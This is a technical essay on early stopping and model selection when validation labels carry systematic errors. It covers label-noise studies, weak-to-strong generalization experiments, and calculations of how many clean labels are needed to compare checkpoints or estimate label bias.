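Toner and Storkey report that noisy stopping matched clean stopping in 93% of the settings and beat no stopping in 75% (44 of 60, or 73%, by their published averages). They counted a match whenever noisy stopping had the higher average or the ranges within one standard deviation of each average overlapped. With three runs per setting, this is a crude test. Squared error on EMNIST counts as a match despite a gap of 21 points, because noisy stopping's results varied so much between runs (53.9 ± 27.9), while squared error on Fashion-MNIST counts as a failure with a gap of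 0.2 points.

Early stopping with noisy validation labels beat early stopping with clean ones, or came within one point of its accuracy, in 49 of the 60 settings. The median gap was below a tenth of a point.

EMNIST is the only one of the ten datasets on which noisy stopping had a lower average accuracy than clean stopping for all six loss functions. Excluding squared error, the gaps ranged from 0.5 to 2.6 points. The researchers corrupted EMNIST by training a linear classifier that was right only 28% of the time and replacing some of the labels with its output. The wrong labels therefore follow a rule that another model can learn from the images, which makes the corruption systematic.

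Under symmetric noise, early stopping on noisy validation labels can go wrong only by chance, because the expected scores rank the checkpoints correctly. It still lowered accuracy by 4.2 points with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. At a noise rate of 60%, the expected differences in score between checkpoints shrink to a third of their true size. Random fluctuations can then hide an improvement for ten epochs, so the patience rule ends the run too soon.

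*A Framework Using Contrastive Learning for Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ciortan, Dupuis and Peel, 2021) reports a CIFAR-100 run with 80% symmetric noise in which clean test accuracy dropped by about 10% after the first 50 epochs. Accuracy on the corrupted validation labels levelled off and then fell, but its changes did not always match those in clean accuracy. With 100 classes and that much noise, a ten-point fall in clean accuracy should lower noisy accuracy by only 1.9 points, so smaller changes are easy to miss.

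On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, training to the end gave the best result for all six loss functions. Early stopping on clean validation labels also fell short, by up to 7.9 points, so noise in the validation labels was not the main cause. Clean stopping should have done about as well as the last checkpoint, or better, if it could have chosen from the whole run. The patience of ten epochs therefore probably ended these runs while accuracy could still improve. Comparing noisy and clean stopping doesn't measure this loss, because both used the same patience. Across all ten datasets, training to the end did best in 16 settings, 14 of which had asymmetric or image-dependent noise.

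### Where noisy stopping broke down

The failure with decision trees, in which noisy accuracy favoured a depth 18 points less accurate than the best one, came from an artificial dataset of 2,000 points in three classes. Under 42% pairwise noise, mistakenly predicting the class that the noise substitutes for the true one adds only 0.16 to the expected noisy error, so a gap of 18 points in clean accuracy can shrink to about three points in noisy accuracy. If Toner and Storkey held out 15% of the points, as they did with the images, the standard error of a validation accuracy near 50% was also about three points. Chance may therefore explain part of the failure. For a small neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked almost together.

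A second test raised the noise rate until the noise was no longer class-preserving. In the asymmetric version of MNIST, the digits 2, 5 and 8 each lose equal shares of their labels to two other digits. Once each share passes a third, both wrong labels are more common than the right one. Up to that rate, stopping on noisy validation labels gave nearly the same accuracy as stopping on clean ones. Above it, the two accuracies diverged immediately, although most of the other digits still had mostly correct labels. On Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise, they diverged at 90%.

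One of the ten datasets, asymmetric CIFAR-100, seems to contradict this result, but its actual noise rate was probably lower than the stated one. The stated noise moves 60% of each class's labels to one other class, which would make the wrong label more common than the right one. A network that learned from such labels should mostly predict the wrong class, yet networks trained with cross-entropy reached 73% clean accuracy under both noisy and clean stopping.

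### Why neural networks did better than the theory predicts

Toner and Storkey had expected noisy stopping to do much worse than clean stopping under most kinds of noise. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain its success, but offer a partial explanation based on the kinds of mistakes a network makes.

Under asymmetric noise, a network's mistakes lower its accuracy on the noisy validation labels less when they match the annotators' mistakes. Early stopping based on those labels can therefore select the wrong checkpoint if the network swaps one kind of mistake for the other during training.

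Toner and Storkey prove that this cannot happen if every kind of mistake becomes rarer until the same epoch and more common after it. Clean and noisy accuracy then both peak at that epoch, since both fall whenever any kind of mistake becomes more common. If some kinds of mistake are rarest a few epochs before others, both accuracies still peak between the first and last of those epochs.

Two small experiments tested this condition. The first used the digits 0, 1 and 2, with 55% of the labels correct, 30% changed to one wrong digit and 15% to the other. The two kinds of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6. The second used five CIFAR classes with half the labels correct, and all four kinds of mistake were rarest at around the same time.

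One of their main results doesn't fit the condition. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, the last checkpoint was more accurate than the one chosen by clean stopping, so at least one kind of mistake must have become rarer again later in training. Noisy and clean stopping still gave similar results there, but perhaps only because both stopped too early.

The explanation is weaker still for noise that varies with the input. With two classes there is only one kind of mistake, so different kinds can't reach their low points at different times. Noisy early stopping can still go wrong, for example when annotators labeling wolves and dogs flip labels only on photographs with fences. For input-dependent noise, Toner and Storkey add the assumption that the network is more accurate where labels are cleaner, but they don't write out the proof. Both of their small experiments used noise that depended only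 on the class, so neither tests that assumption.

### Labels from keyword rules

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, compared injected noise with errors from a real labelling process. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by today's standards, to classify texts. They injected noise into the labels of AG-News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews. For real errors, they used news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two West African languages. Other researchers had labelled these headlines automatically from lists of keywords. The rule for the topic "Africa", for example, looked for the names of African countries and their capitals. Human annotators had labelled the same headlines correctly, so the researchers could measure the errors in both the keyword labels and BERT's predictions.

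The last column below gives the average difference in test accuracy between early stopping on noisy validation labels and on clean ones. For Hausa and Yorùbá, the average covers two training procedures.

| Dataset | Wrong training labels | Trained on clean labels | Trained on noisy labels, noisy stopping | Trained on noisy labels, no stopping | Noisy versus clean stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
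| AG-News | 40%, symmetric | 94.4% | 92.4% | 84.5% | 0.1 points |
| AG-News | 70%, symmetric | 94.4% | 85.5% | 43.8% | 2.0 points |
| AG-News | 45%, pairwise | 94.4% | 88.9% | 64.7% | 2.0 points |
| IMDB | 40%, two classes | 94.0% | 85.9% | 65.1% | 1.7 points |
| Yorùbá | 33%, keyword rules | 74.5% | 64.7% | 63.9% | 1.0 to 1.9 points |
| Hausa | 50%, keyword rules | 83.6% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 1.1 to 1.9 points |

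Early stopping saved more than 40 points on AG-News with 70% symmetric noise but none on Hausa with keyword-rule labels, although keyword rules look no worse than heavy injected noise in the table's last column. The wrong labels lowered the Hausa classifier's accuracy by almost 37 points compared with training on clean labels, and stopping on clean validation labels would have recovered at most about two of those points. Nearly all of the loss was therefore present even at the best checkpoint of the run, so no stopping rule could have avoided it. On Yorùbá, clean stopping would have recovered between a tenth and a fifth of the ten points lost.

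Even the small gaps on Hausa and Yorùbá are not good evidence that keyword errors caused training to stop at the wrong point. The validation sets contained only 290 and 189 headlines, so a measured accuracy could easily be off by three points by chance.

The theory did not guarantee a good choice on Hausa, because the noise there is not class-preserving. Wrong labels outnumber correct ones for the topic "Nigeria". The rules often label political news "Nigeria", and they label many other headlines "world".

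Losses on individual training examples help explain the difference between the two kinds of noise. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues recorded these losses when early stopping ended training, and tested how well a high loss identified a wrong label. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher loss than a randomly chosen right one. It was above 90% on AG-News with 70% symmetric noise. It was much lower on the keyword-labelled headlines, so BERT had learned right and wrong labels there at similar rates. The team suggests that errors tied to particular words are easier to learn.

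Correcting BERT's training with the true rates at which each topic was mislabelled as another did little for the keyword-labelled headlines in Yorùbá and Hausa. Accuracy rose only from 64.7% to 66.0% on Yorùbá, and fell slightly on Hausa, from 47.0% to 46.6%. On AG-News with 45% pairwise noise, the same correction raised accuracy from 88.9% to 92.9%. The rates describe each topic as a whole, so they don't capture that a keyword rule mislabels the particular headlines containing a misleading word.

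*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) tests other remedies on the same headlines, again with noisy early stopping. The best one trains two classifiers and uses only the examples on which they agree. It raised accuracy from 47.0% to 49.3% on Hausa and from 64.7% to 68.1% on Yorùbá. Training on clean labels gave 82.7% on Hausa and 76.2% on Yorùbá. Two classifiers that have learned the same keyword rule will also agree on its mistakes, which may be why the gains were small.

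### Biased outlines and ambiguous examples

Medical image segmentation allows a more direct comparison between systematic and unpredictable errors. A segmentation network marks every pixel of a scan that belongs to a tumour, and learns from outlines experts have drawn. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, distorted the outlines of brain tumours in several ways and trained four kinds of network on them. They compared the networks' output with the original outlines using the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap between two shapes divided by the sum of their areas.

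| Change to the training outlines | Fall in Dice score |
|---|---|
| Small random warps | None measurable |
| Unrealistically large random warps | 4% to 6% |
| Every outline moved 5 pixels the same way | About 10% |
| Every outline moved 30 pixels the same way | About 53% for three networks, 27% for the fourth |
| Left half of every tumour removed | 5% to 8% |
| Random rectangles removed, varying from nothing to the whole tumour | None |

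A small consistent shift did more damage than a large random distortion. But the design favours that result, because the researchers drew a new random warp each time they gave the network an image. Over many epochs the network could average the warps out, which it can't do when a dataset contains one badly drawn outline per image. When the researchers instead introduced a fixed random error, by permanently pairing some scans with other patients' outlines, accuracy fell far more than when they discarded those scans.

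Networks also learn some consistent errors more readily than others. A perfect outline of only the right half of a tumour gets a Dice score of 0.67, a third below the maximum. Networks trained on labels missing the left half lost much less than that, so they had only partly learned to omit it. A constant shift may be easier to learn because it moves every pixel of every outline in the same way.

Vorontsov and Kadoury changed only the training outlines. If they had also shifted the validation outlines by the same 30 pixels, a network that reproduced the shift exactly would have received a perfect validation score. An earlier paper on brain tumours, *Quantitative Impact of Label Noise on the Quality of Segmentation* (2019), compared a real network with a hypothetical "perfect model" that had learned the simulated biases exactly.

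In *How Does Label Noise Affect the Learning Curves of Graph Neural Networks?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Markov (2026) measured the damage from structured noise that remains when the validation labels are clean. Markov trained networks to classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and compared symmetric noise with errors on ambiguous nodes, those least typical of their own class. Each mislabelled ambiguous node received the label of the most similar other class, as a non-expert might confuse two neighbouring research fields. Training stopped when the error on clean validation labels had not improved for 50 epochs.

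The results below are averages over 20 runs. They use the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, averaged over the classes:

| Graph | Clean labels | 30% symmetric | 30% on ambiguous nodes | 50% symmetric | 50% on ambiguous nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Pubmed (citations) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
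| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

Label errors on ambiguous nodes always reduced accuracy more than symmetric noise at the same rate. On Pubmed with 30% noise, the loss was twice as large, even though clean labels determined the stopping point. The thesis tested only one type of network, and it did not measure how much more accuracy would be lost with a corrupted validation set.

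### Errors shared by training and test labels

The experiments on text and tumours measured how badly models learn from biased labels. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, shows how such models score when the validation labels contain similar errors. Its training and validation labels come from the same kind of process, and researchers commonly rank finished models on the validation set.

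Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten widely used test sets for wrong labels. Software flagged suspicious examples, and five online workers checked each one. They found wrong labels on 2,916 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or almost 6%. The workers agreed on a single correct label for 1,428 of these.

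The researchers then scored models on these mislabelled images against both the original and the corrected labels. Large networks such as NASNet did better than small ones such as ResNet-18 on the original labels but worse on the corrected ones. The large networks had learned patterns in the labelling errors and applied them to new images, so the original labels gave them credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues stress that this is not ordinary overfitting, since the larger models do generalise better to the original labels.

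Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models over the whole validation set, because the mislabelled images were too few to outweigh the rest. But if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Like a larger model, a later checkpoint might have learned the annotators' errors better, but the study compared only finished models.

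Error rates also vary widely between categories. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that ecologists checked 13,450 ImageNet validation images, mostly of wild animals, and found 12% of the labels wrong. In some categories, more than 90% were wrong. The most common recorded label for the animals in those categories may well be wrong, so the noise there is probably not class-preserving.

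*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that earlier models had failed to classify. This selection also collects mislabelled images, because a model that classifies one correctly is scored as wrong. Correcting the labels changed the models' accuracy more than their ranking. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.90, which means that about one pair of models in twenty swapped order. Under stricter scoring of the half of the benchmark that comes from ImageNet, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. The true effect may be larger, because the judges who supplied corrections missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

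Successive checkpoints are usually more alike than different models are, so shared label errors could more easily reverse their ranking. When two checkpoints have nearly the same clean error, choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy. Larger losses occur only when the recorded error is lower over a whole stretch of training than over another stretch with much lower clean error, as in the regression example of flats with balconies.

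### What injected noise leaves out

In most of the datasets that Toner and Storkey used, the chance of each label error depended only on an image's class, so no recognisable group within a class had mostly wrong labels. Such groups made early stopping fail on the landed aircraft and the whales. A high success rate across 60 settings therefore doesn't predict what happens when annotators consistently misjudge one breed of dog or a keyword rule mislabels texts containing one phrase.

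Injected noise also only swaps labels among the dataset's own classes. In scraped data, the correct class may not be one of them, as when a dataset of animals includes a photograph of the golfer Tiger Woods labelled "tiger". Toner and Storkey did not test noise of this kind. They also caution that their results assume plenty of data, and the Hausa and Yorùbá validation sets fall well short of that.

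They left out Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing images from the internet, saying it has no clean validation labels. However, Ciortan and colleagues describe clean validation and test sets for it, with about 14,000 and 10,000 images. Researchers could hold out some of the noisy training images as a second validation set, then compare early stopping on noisy labels with early stopping on clean labels in a dataset whose errors were not artificially injected.

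## What happens when a weaker model supplies all the labels?

The keyword rules that labelled the Hausa headlines make the same mistake whenever the same words appear. A small neural network used as a labeller behaves similarly, because its label depends only on the input. If it labels both the training and validation sets for a larger network, all of the label error is systematic corruption.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem they expected in the future. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, but people may be unable to judge the output of systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a weak model takes the place of the human judge.

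### The experiment and its score

The experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on clean labels for half of the data, and use it to label the other half.
2. Train a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on clean labels. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

All three models then take the same test, which has clean labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

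PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

In one experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, which classified 56.6% of ImageNet test photographs correctly. The student was a simple classifier that used the features of a stronger network, and it reached 60.7%. The same classifier reached 63.7% with clean labels, so the student recovered 4.1 points of a 7.1-point gap, a PGR of about 58%. With features from an even stronger network, the student reached 64.2%, but the PGR was only 42% because that classifier reached 74.9% with clean labels.

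### Agreement with the supervisor

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no task. A perfect student gives the opposite answer whenever the supervisor is wrong, so it agrees with only 70% of the supervisor's validation labels. A copy of the supervisor agrees with all of them, so noisy early stopping would choose the copy, even though it is right only 70% of the time and has a PGR of zero.

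For students in between, let a be the share of the supervisor's correct answers that the student also gives, and m the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it repeats. Then

- agreement = 0.7a + 0.3m
- accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − m).

Each repeated mistake raises agreement by as much as it lowers accuracy. Some invented checkpoints show the effect:

| Checkpoint | Correct answers matched (a) | Mistakes repeated (m) | Agreement | Accuracy |
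|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Early | 92% | 40% | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| Late | 97% | 80% | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Copy of the supervisor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Perfect student | 100% | 0% | 70.0% | 100% |

Agreement with the supervisor's labels correctly ranks the early checkpoint above the untrained one, but then keeps rising while accuracy falls. If the 30% of wrong labels were random flips, the perfect student would have the highest agreement. Wherever the supervisor is wrong, the recorded label is always the wrong one, so its errors are not class-preserving.

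### Overfitting within a single epoch

Burns and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, and on chess puzzles, where the goal was to find the best move. The third task was to predict which of two replies people prefer, using OpenAI's data for ChatGPT's reward model.

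| Task | Typical PGR | How training ended | Gain in PGR from clean stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Noisy early stopping, within two epochs | 15 points over the last checkpoint, 10 over noisy stopping |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to above 40% | After five epochs | Not reported |
| Reward model | About 10% | After one epoch | About 5 points over the last checkpoint |

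On the language datasets, noisy stopping therefore achieved roughly a third of the improvement that perfect stopping did. If a supervisor had 70% accuracy and the ceiling were 90%, the missing ten points of PGR would be two points of accuracy. The true loss may be a little smaller, because Burns and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its measured test accuracy, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

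When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then dropped well before the end of the first epoch. The student was learning a pattern in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples. Repeated exposure to individual labels can't explain the drop, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. When the two models were closer in size, accuracy usually rose throughout training.

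For the reward model, clean stopping raised PGR from about 10% to about 15%, so most of the gap remained even at the best stopping point. Burns and colleagues recovered more of it by first training the student to predict the text of the dialogues, without preference labels. Together with clean stopping, this raised PGR to 30–40%.

On the language datasets, they also trained with an "auxiliary confidence loss", which replaces part of each weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For large differences in model size, it also reduced the advantage of clean over noisy stopping from 15 points of PGR to about 5.

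### Later experiments with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. It trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion. Training lasted up to three epochs, and the group kept the Llama checkpoint whose predictions best ranked the validation examples, as measured against the weak labels. A separate test set had clean labels.

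PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Stopping on weak validation labels therefore did not eliminate the student's advantage, but EleutherAI did not compare it with stopping on clean labels, so how much the weak labels hurt the student is unknown. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, a difference that could be due to chance. EleutherAI also used the trained student to relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement.

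Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, tried to remove the supervisor's errors before the student could learn them. They worked with mathematics problems, and their method has two stages:

1. The supervisor answers every question ten times. The method keeps questions on which enough of the ten answers agree, and trains the student on the most common answer.
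2. This student answers the discarded questions several times. Its consistent answers join the first set, and the original strong model trains on both.

The second stage is needed because strict filtering removes the hard questions. On MATH, the harder of two benchmarks, filtering lowered the average difficulty of the questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. Past a certain point, stricter filtering made the student worse.

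| Models and benchmark | Ordinary training | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 75.2% (PGR 7.2%) | 80.3% (98.6%) | 81.5% (120.5%) |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 62.4% (51.4%) | 71.1% (83.3%) | 72.9% (90.0%) |
| Deepseek, MATH | 16.8% (65.9%) | 21.2% (119.5%) | 21.8% (126.8%) |

Shi and colleagues also report a gain for Llama 3 on MATH, where the second stage added three correct answers out of 500, but the accuracies and PGRs they give for it don't match. PGR exaggerates the improvement for Llama 3 on GSM8K. The supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart, so a 6.3-point gain in accuracy became a 113-point gain in PGR. A PGR above 100% is possible because the ceiling is just the accuracy of one model trained on the reference answers.

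These are the best results across several filtering thresholds, and without true answers a practitioner wouldn't know which threshold to use. The filter also misses systematic errors. If a supervisor makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, it appears completely confident, so its wrong answer stays in the training set.

### Why a student can still beat its supervisor

A student that imitates its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero, so a student can improve on its supervisor only by failing to reproduce some of the supervisor's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for regression with students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. In the simplest case, the true function is among those the student can represent, and the student learns whichever of these functions most closely matches the labels.

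The supervisor's mean squared error then splits into a part I that the student can represent and a part O that it can't. The student inherits I and filters out O:

- supervisor's error = I + O
- student's error = I
- disagreement between them = O.

If I is 1 and O is 4, the student reduces the error from the supervisor's 5 to 1, and its validation error against the supervisor's labels is 4, equal to the improvement. A student that could represent all of the supervisor's errors would have a validation error of zero and would not improve on the supervisor.

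High disagreement alone is not a good sign, since an untrained student also disagrees with its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a more general bound, in which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement, plus a residual. This bound guarantees an improvement only if the disagreement exceeds the residual.

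If the student can't represent the true function either, it adds error of its own. Li and Cai give two cases in which the supervisor has an average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. By the two-worlds argument, we can't always tell from unlabelled data whether a student will improve on its supervisor, though a few clean labels can help.

Large networks can represent almost any error, so the order in which they learn matters more. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with a fixed random first layer, where the student is simply wider than the supervisor. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) extends the analysis to every stopping time. In the second paper, the supervisor has perfect training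 data, and its only source of error is its limited width.

The supervisor's function splits into unrelated components, and the student learns each at its own rate, as in the earlier two-rate example. Noisy early stopping again never stops training, and the student eventually becomes a copy of its supervisor. The student's clean error can still fall and then rise along the way, because many of the supervisor's errors lie in components that the student learns slowly.

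Stopping at the right time can greatly reduce the student's error, but only up to a limit. In Oliveira and Paquette's approximation, if the true function has a mean square of 1, the student's error can't fall below the square of the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's error is at least 0.01. A well-chosen stopping time achieves an error of this order for targets with a single level of complexity.

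When a target has both simple and complex parts, there can be no single stopping time that suits both. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, by the time the student has learned a small complex part, it has also copied the supervisor's errors on the main part. If the supervisor missed the complex part altogether, the student can't recover it at any stopping time. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) likewise finds that, in linear regression, what the supervisor misses limits how well the student can do.

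Students can sometimes fill such gaps from other examples or earlier training. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove for one nonlinear model that a student can learn easy features from its supervisor and rely on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) shows how correctly labelled examples can teach a student model to use signals that its supervisor can't. Each of the paper's artificial examples contains easy signals, hard signals or both. The supervisor can only use easy signals, so it guesses on the 30% of examples that have none, and its accuracy is 85%. When both kinds of signal are present, the easy one leads the supervisor to the right label, and the student can learn which label the hard one indicates.

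The result depended on how many examples the supervisor labelled:

- **75 examples:** the student fitted every label and ended up about as accurate as its supervisor.
- **2,000 examples:** the student beat its supervisor without early stopping.
- **20,000 examples:** the student became nearly perfect early on, while it still disagreed with about 15% of its training labels. With further training it fitted more of the wrong labels and lost accuracy.

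Weak validation labels might not have revealed the late decline in the largest run. On examples without easy signals, the supervisor is right half the time. A perfect student would therefore agree with it on half of these examples, and so would a student that guesses independently. If the student learned to reproduce the supervisor's guesses, agreement would rise.

### Equally accurate supervisors with different errors

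Burns and colleagues directly tested how much the type of error matters. They trained supervisors on only some of the features that a language model computes for a set of science questions. A student with all the features could reproduce these supervisors exactly, and it was hardly more accurate than they were. The researchers then took correct labels and flipped some at random until their accuracy matched that of the supervisors' labels, which was between about 58% and 85%. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

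In another test, the researchers used different rules to choose which labels to flip but kept the number of errors the same. PGR varied widely. When the errors were on the longest questions, the student learned them much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. When the errors were random, the student often improved throughout training. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether early stopping will work.

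The most extreme test included the supervisor's answer in every question, which made imitation trivial. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

### Labels from people

This last test matters for human labels because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so Burns and colleagues expect future models to be good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. In the main experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but those students had never trained specifically to predict the output of small models, so imitation may have been unusually difficult for them.

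The language tasks may also have been unusually easy to learn from weak labels. The students' pretraining text probably included similar questions with correct answers, but written answers may not exist for problems beyond human ability. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this objection because the stronger networks had learned their features without class labels. However, identifying what is in a photograph is still within human ability.

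Burns and colleagues suggested using third-grade pupils as supervisors to see whether the results hold for human errors. That test would still need an adult who knows the answers, because PGR can't be calculated without clean labels. If nobody can check the labels, a rising validation score may mean that the student is getting better either at the task or at predicting what its human supervisors believe. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalises as intended, confirming that it has done so requires something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

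## How far do a few clean labels go?

A few hundred clean labels are usually enough to tell a good checkpoint from a much worse one. The number needed depends on how far apart the two checkpoints' clean error rates are and how often their predictions differ.

### Choosing between two checkpoints

Suppose checkpoint A's accuracy on new examples is 2 percentage points higher than checkpoint B's, and their predictions differ on 10% of examples. A practitioner draws n examples at random, gets clean labels for them and scores each one: +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the difference in accuracy, Δ = 0.02.

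Examples on which the checkpoints agree always score 0. The average squared score is therefore at most the disagreement rate, d = 0.10, and the variance is at most d − Δ² = 0.0996. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance/n), which shrinks to 0.02 when

n = 1.96² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 957,

or roughly 960 examples. Testing both checkpoints on the same examples keeps this number down. With separate samples and accuracies around 85%, each sample would need about 2,450 examples.

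Most of the 960 examples don't need a label. The practitioner can run both checkpoints on all of them and ask an expert to label only the 96 or so on which the predictions differ. In a two-class task, A is right on about 60% of those, so the test is whether its share differs from 50%. This takes roughly 1.96² × (d/Δ)² labels. They measure the difference in accuracy between the checkpoints, but not the accuracy of either.

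With 960 examples, A gets the higher score about 97.5% of the time. A practitioner who only wants to pick the better checkpoint, and accepts a 90% chance of being right, needs about 410 examples and 41 labels.

Showing that the difference is statistically significant takes more examples. At 960, the margin of error equals the true difference, so about half of all samples would fail to show a significant difference. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the standard formula, which replaces 1.96 with 1.96 + 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. That doubles the requirement to about 1,950 examples, or 195 labels.

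Comparing more checkpoints also raises the requirement, because each comparison is another chance for a false result. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. Ten checkpoints require nine comparisons if the practitioner tests each one against a favourite fixed in advance, and 45 if every pair matters:

| Comparisons | Examples for 50% power | Examples for 80% power |
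|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 1,950 |
| 9 | 1,920 | 3,250 |
| 45 | 2,650 | 4,190 |

The expert must then label every example on which any of the compared checkpoints disagree. Comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints takes fewer labels than comparing many neighbouring ones. If two neighbours differ by half a point in accuracy and disagree on 3% of examples, separating them takes about 4,600 examples, of which the expert must label about 138, and the wrong choice would lower accuracy by only half a point.

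Detecting large errors in regression takes far fewer labels. In the invented example of estimating the area of flats, checkpoint A had a clean error of 16 and checkpoint C, which had learned to add the balconies, had 54. If their other errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 62 across flats. A surveyor would need to measure only about 21 flats to detect the mean difference of 38 with 80% power (7.85 × 62²/38²).

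### Relabelling a sample to find the bias

Clean labels can also show whether the recorded targets are biased. An expert measures the true target for a random sample, and the practitioner averages the recorded target minus the true one. This average estimates the mean of the bias function b(x).

Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 0.29, as they do when every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to be added to the target. Detecting a mean bias of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes

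n = (1.96 × 0.29 / 0.05)² ≈ 130

pairs, or about 260 for 80% power. In Toner and Storkey's regression example, the mean bias is 0.5, so a handful of pairs would reveal it.

Overestimates in one group can cancel underestimates in another, so the practitioner should also average the differences separately within groups, such as flats with and without balconies. Collecting 130 pairs from a group that makes up 2% of the data would take about 6,500 random examples, so drawing the same number from every group needs fewer examples. With ten groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 130 to about 265 pairs in each.

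A practitioner who does not know which groups matter can train a simple model on half of the relabelled sample to predict the label error from the input. If the model predicts the errors in the other half better than their average does, the bias varies with the input. In classification, looking at the wrong labels may be enough. If someone relabelled 100 aircraft from the dataset in which every landed aircraft was labelled "automobile", about 27 labels would be wrong, all of them on landed aircraft.

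An average across categories can hide one whose labels are worse than random. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used a general medical image model to label chest X-rays for 15 categories. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where random guessing gives 0.5, to measure how well the model ranked the scans for each category. The AUC for "no finding" was 0.284, which means the model tended to rank scans with no finding below scans with findings.

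A practitioner can choose a checkpoint without knowing the whole bias function. The gap between checkpoints s and t measured on noisy validation labels is off by 2E[(h_s − h_t)b], where h_s and h_t are their predictions. To estimate this quantity from the relabelled sample, the practitioner multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the label error for each example, then averages the products and doubles the result. Unpredictable noise averages out. For checkpoints C and A, the estimate should be close to 100, and adding 100 to the noisy gap of −62 gives the clean gap of 38.

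### Correcting the training labels

Subtracting an estimate of the bias from the training targets can help more than stopping early. In the two-rate example, where the recorded target was u + 0.5v instead of u, stopping at the best possible point gave a clean error of about 0.0185 in the run that learned the signal faster and 0.25 in the other.

Suppose the practitioner knows that the bias is some multiple of v and estimates the multiple from 130 relabelled examples, whose targets also contain unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 0.29. The average squared error of the estimate is about 0.29²/130 ≈ 0.0006. If the practitioner subtracts the estimated bias from every training target and trains to the end on plenty of data, the clean error is also about 0.0006. This is almost thirty times lower than the clean error from perfect stopping in the better run, and the result doesn't depend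 on which part the model learns first. Even ten relabelled examples would reduce the clean error to about 0.01.

This correction works so well because the example assumes the practitioner knows the form of the bias. If an agent counts only covered balconies, subtracting 10 m² from every flat with a balcony corrects the labels for flats with covered balconies but makes the labels for flats with uncovered ones too low. A second relabelled sample can show whether the corrected targets are still biased.

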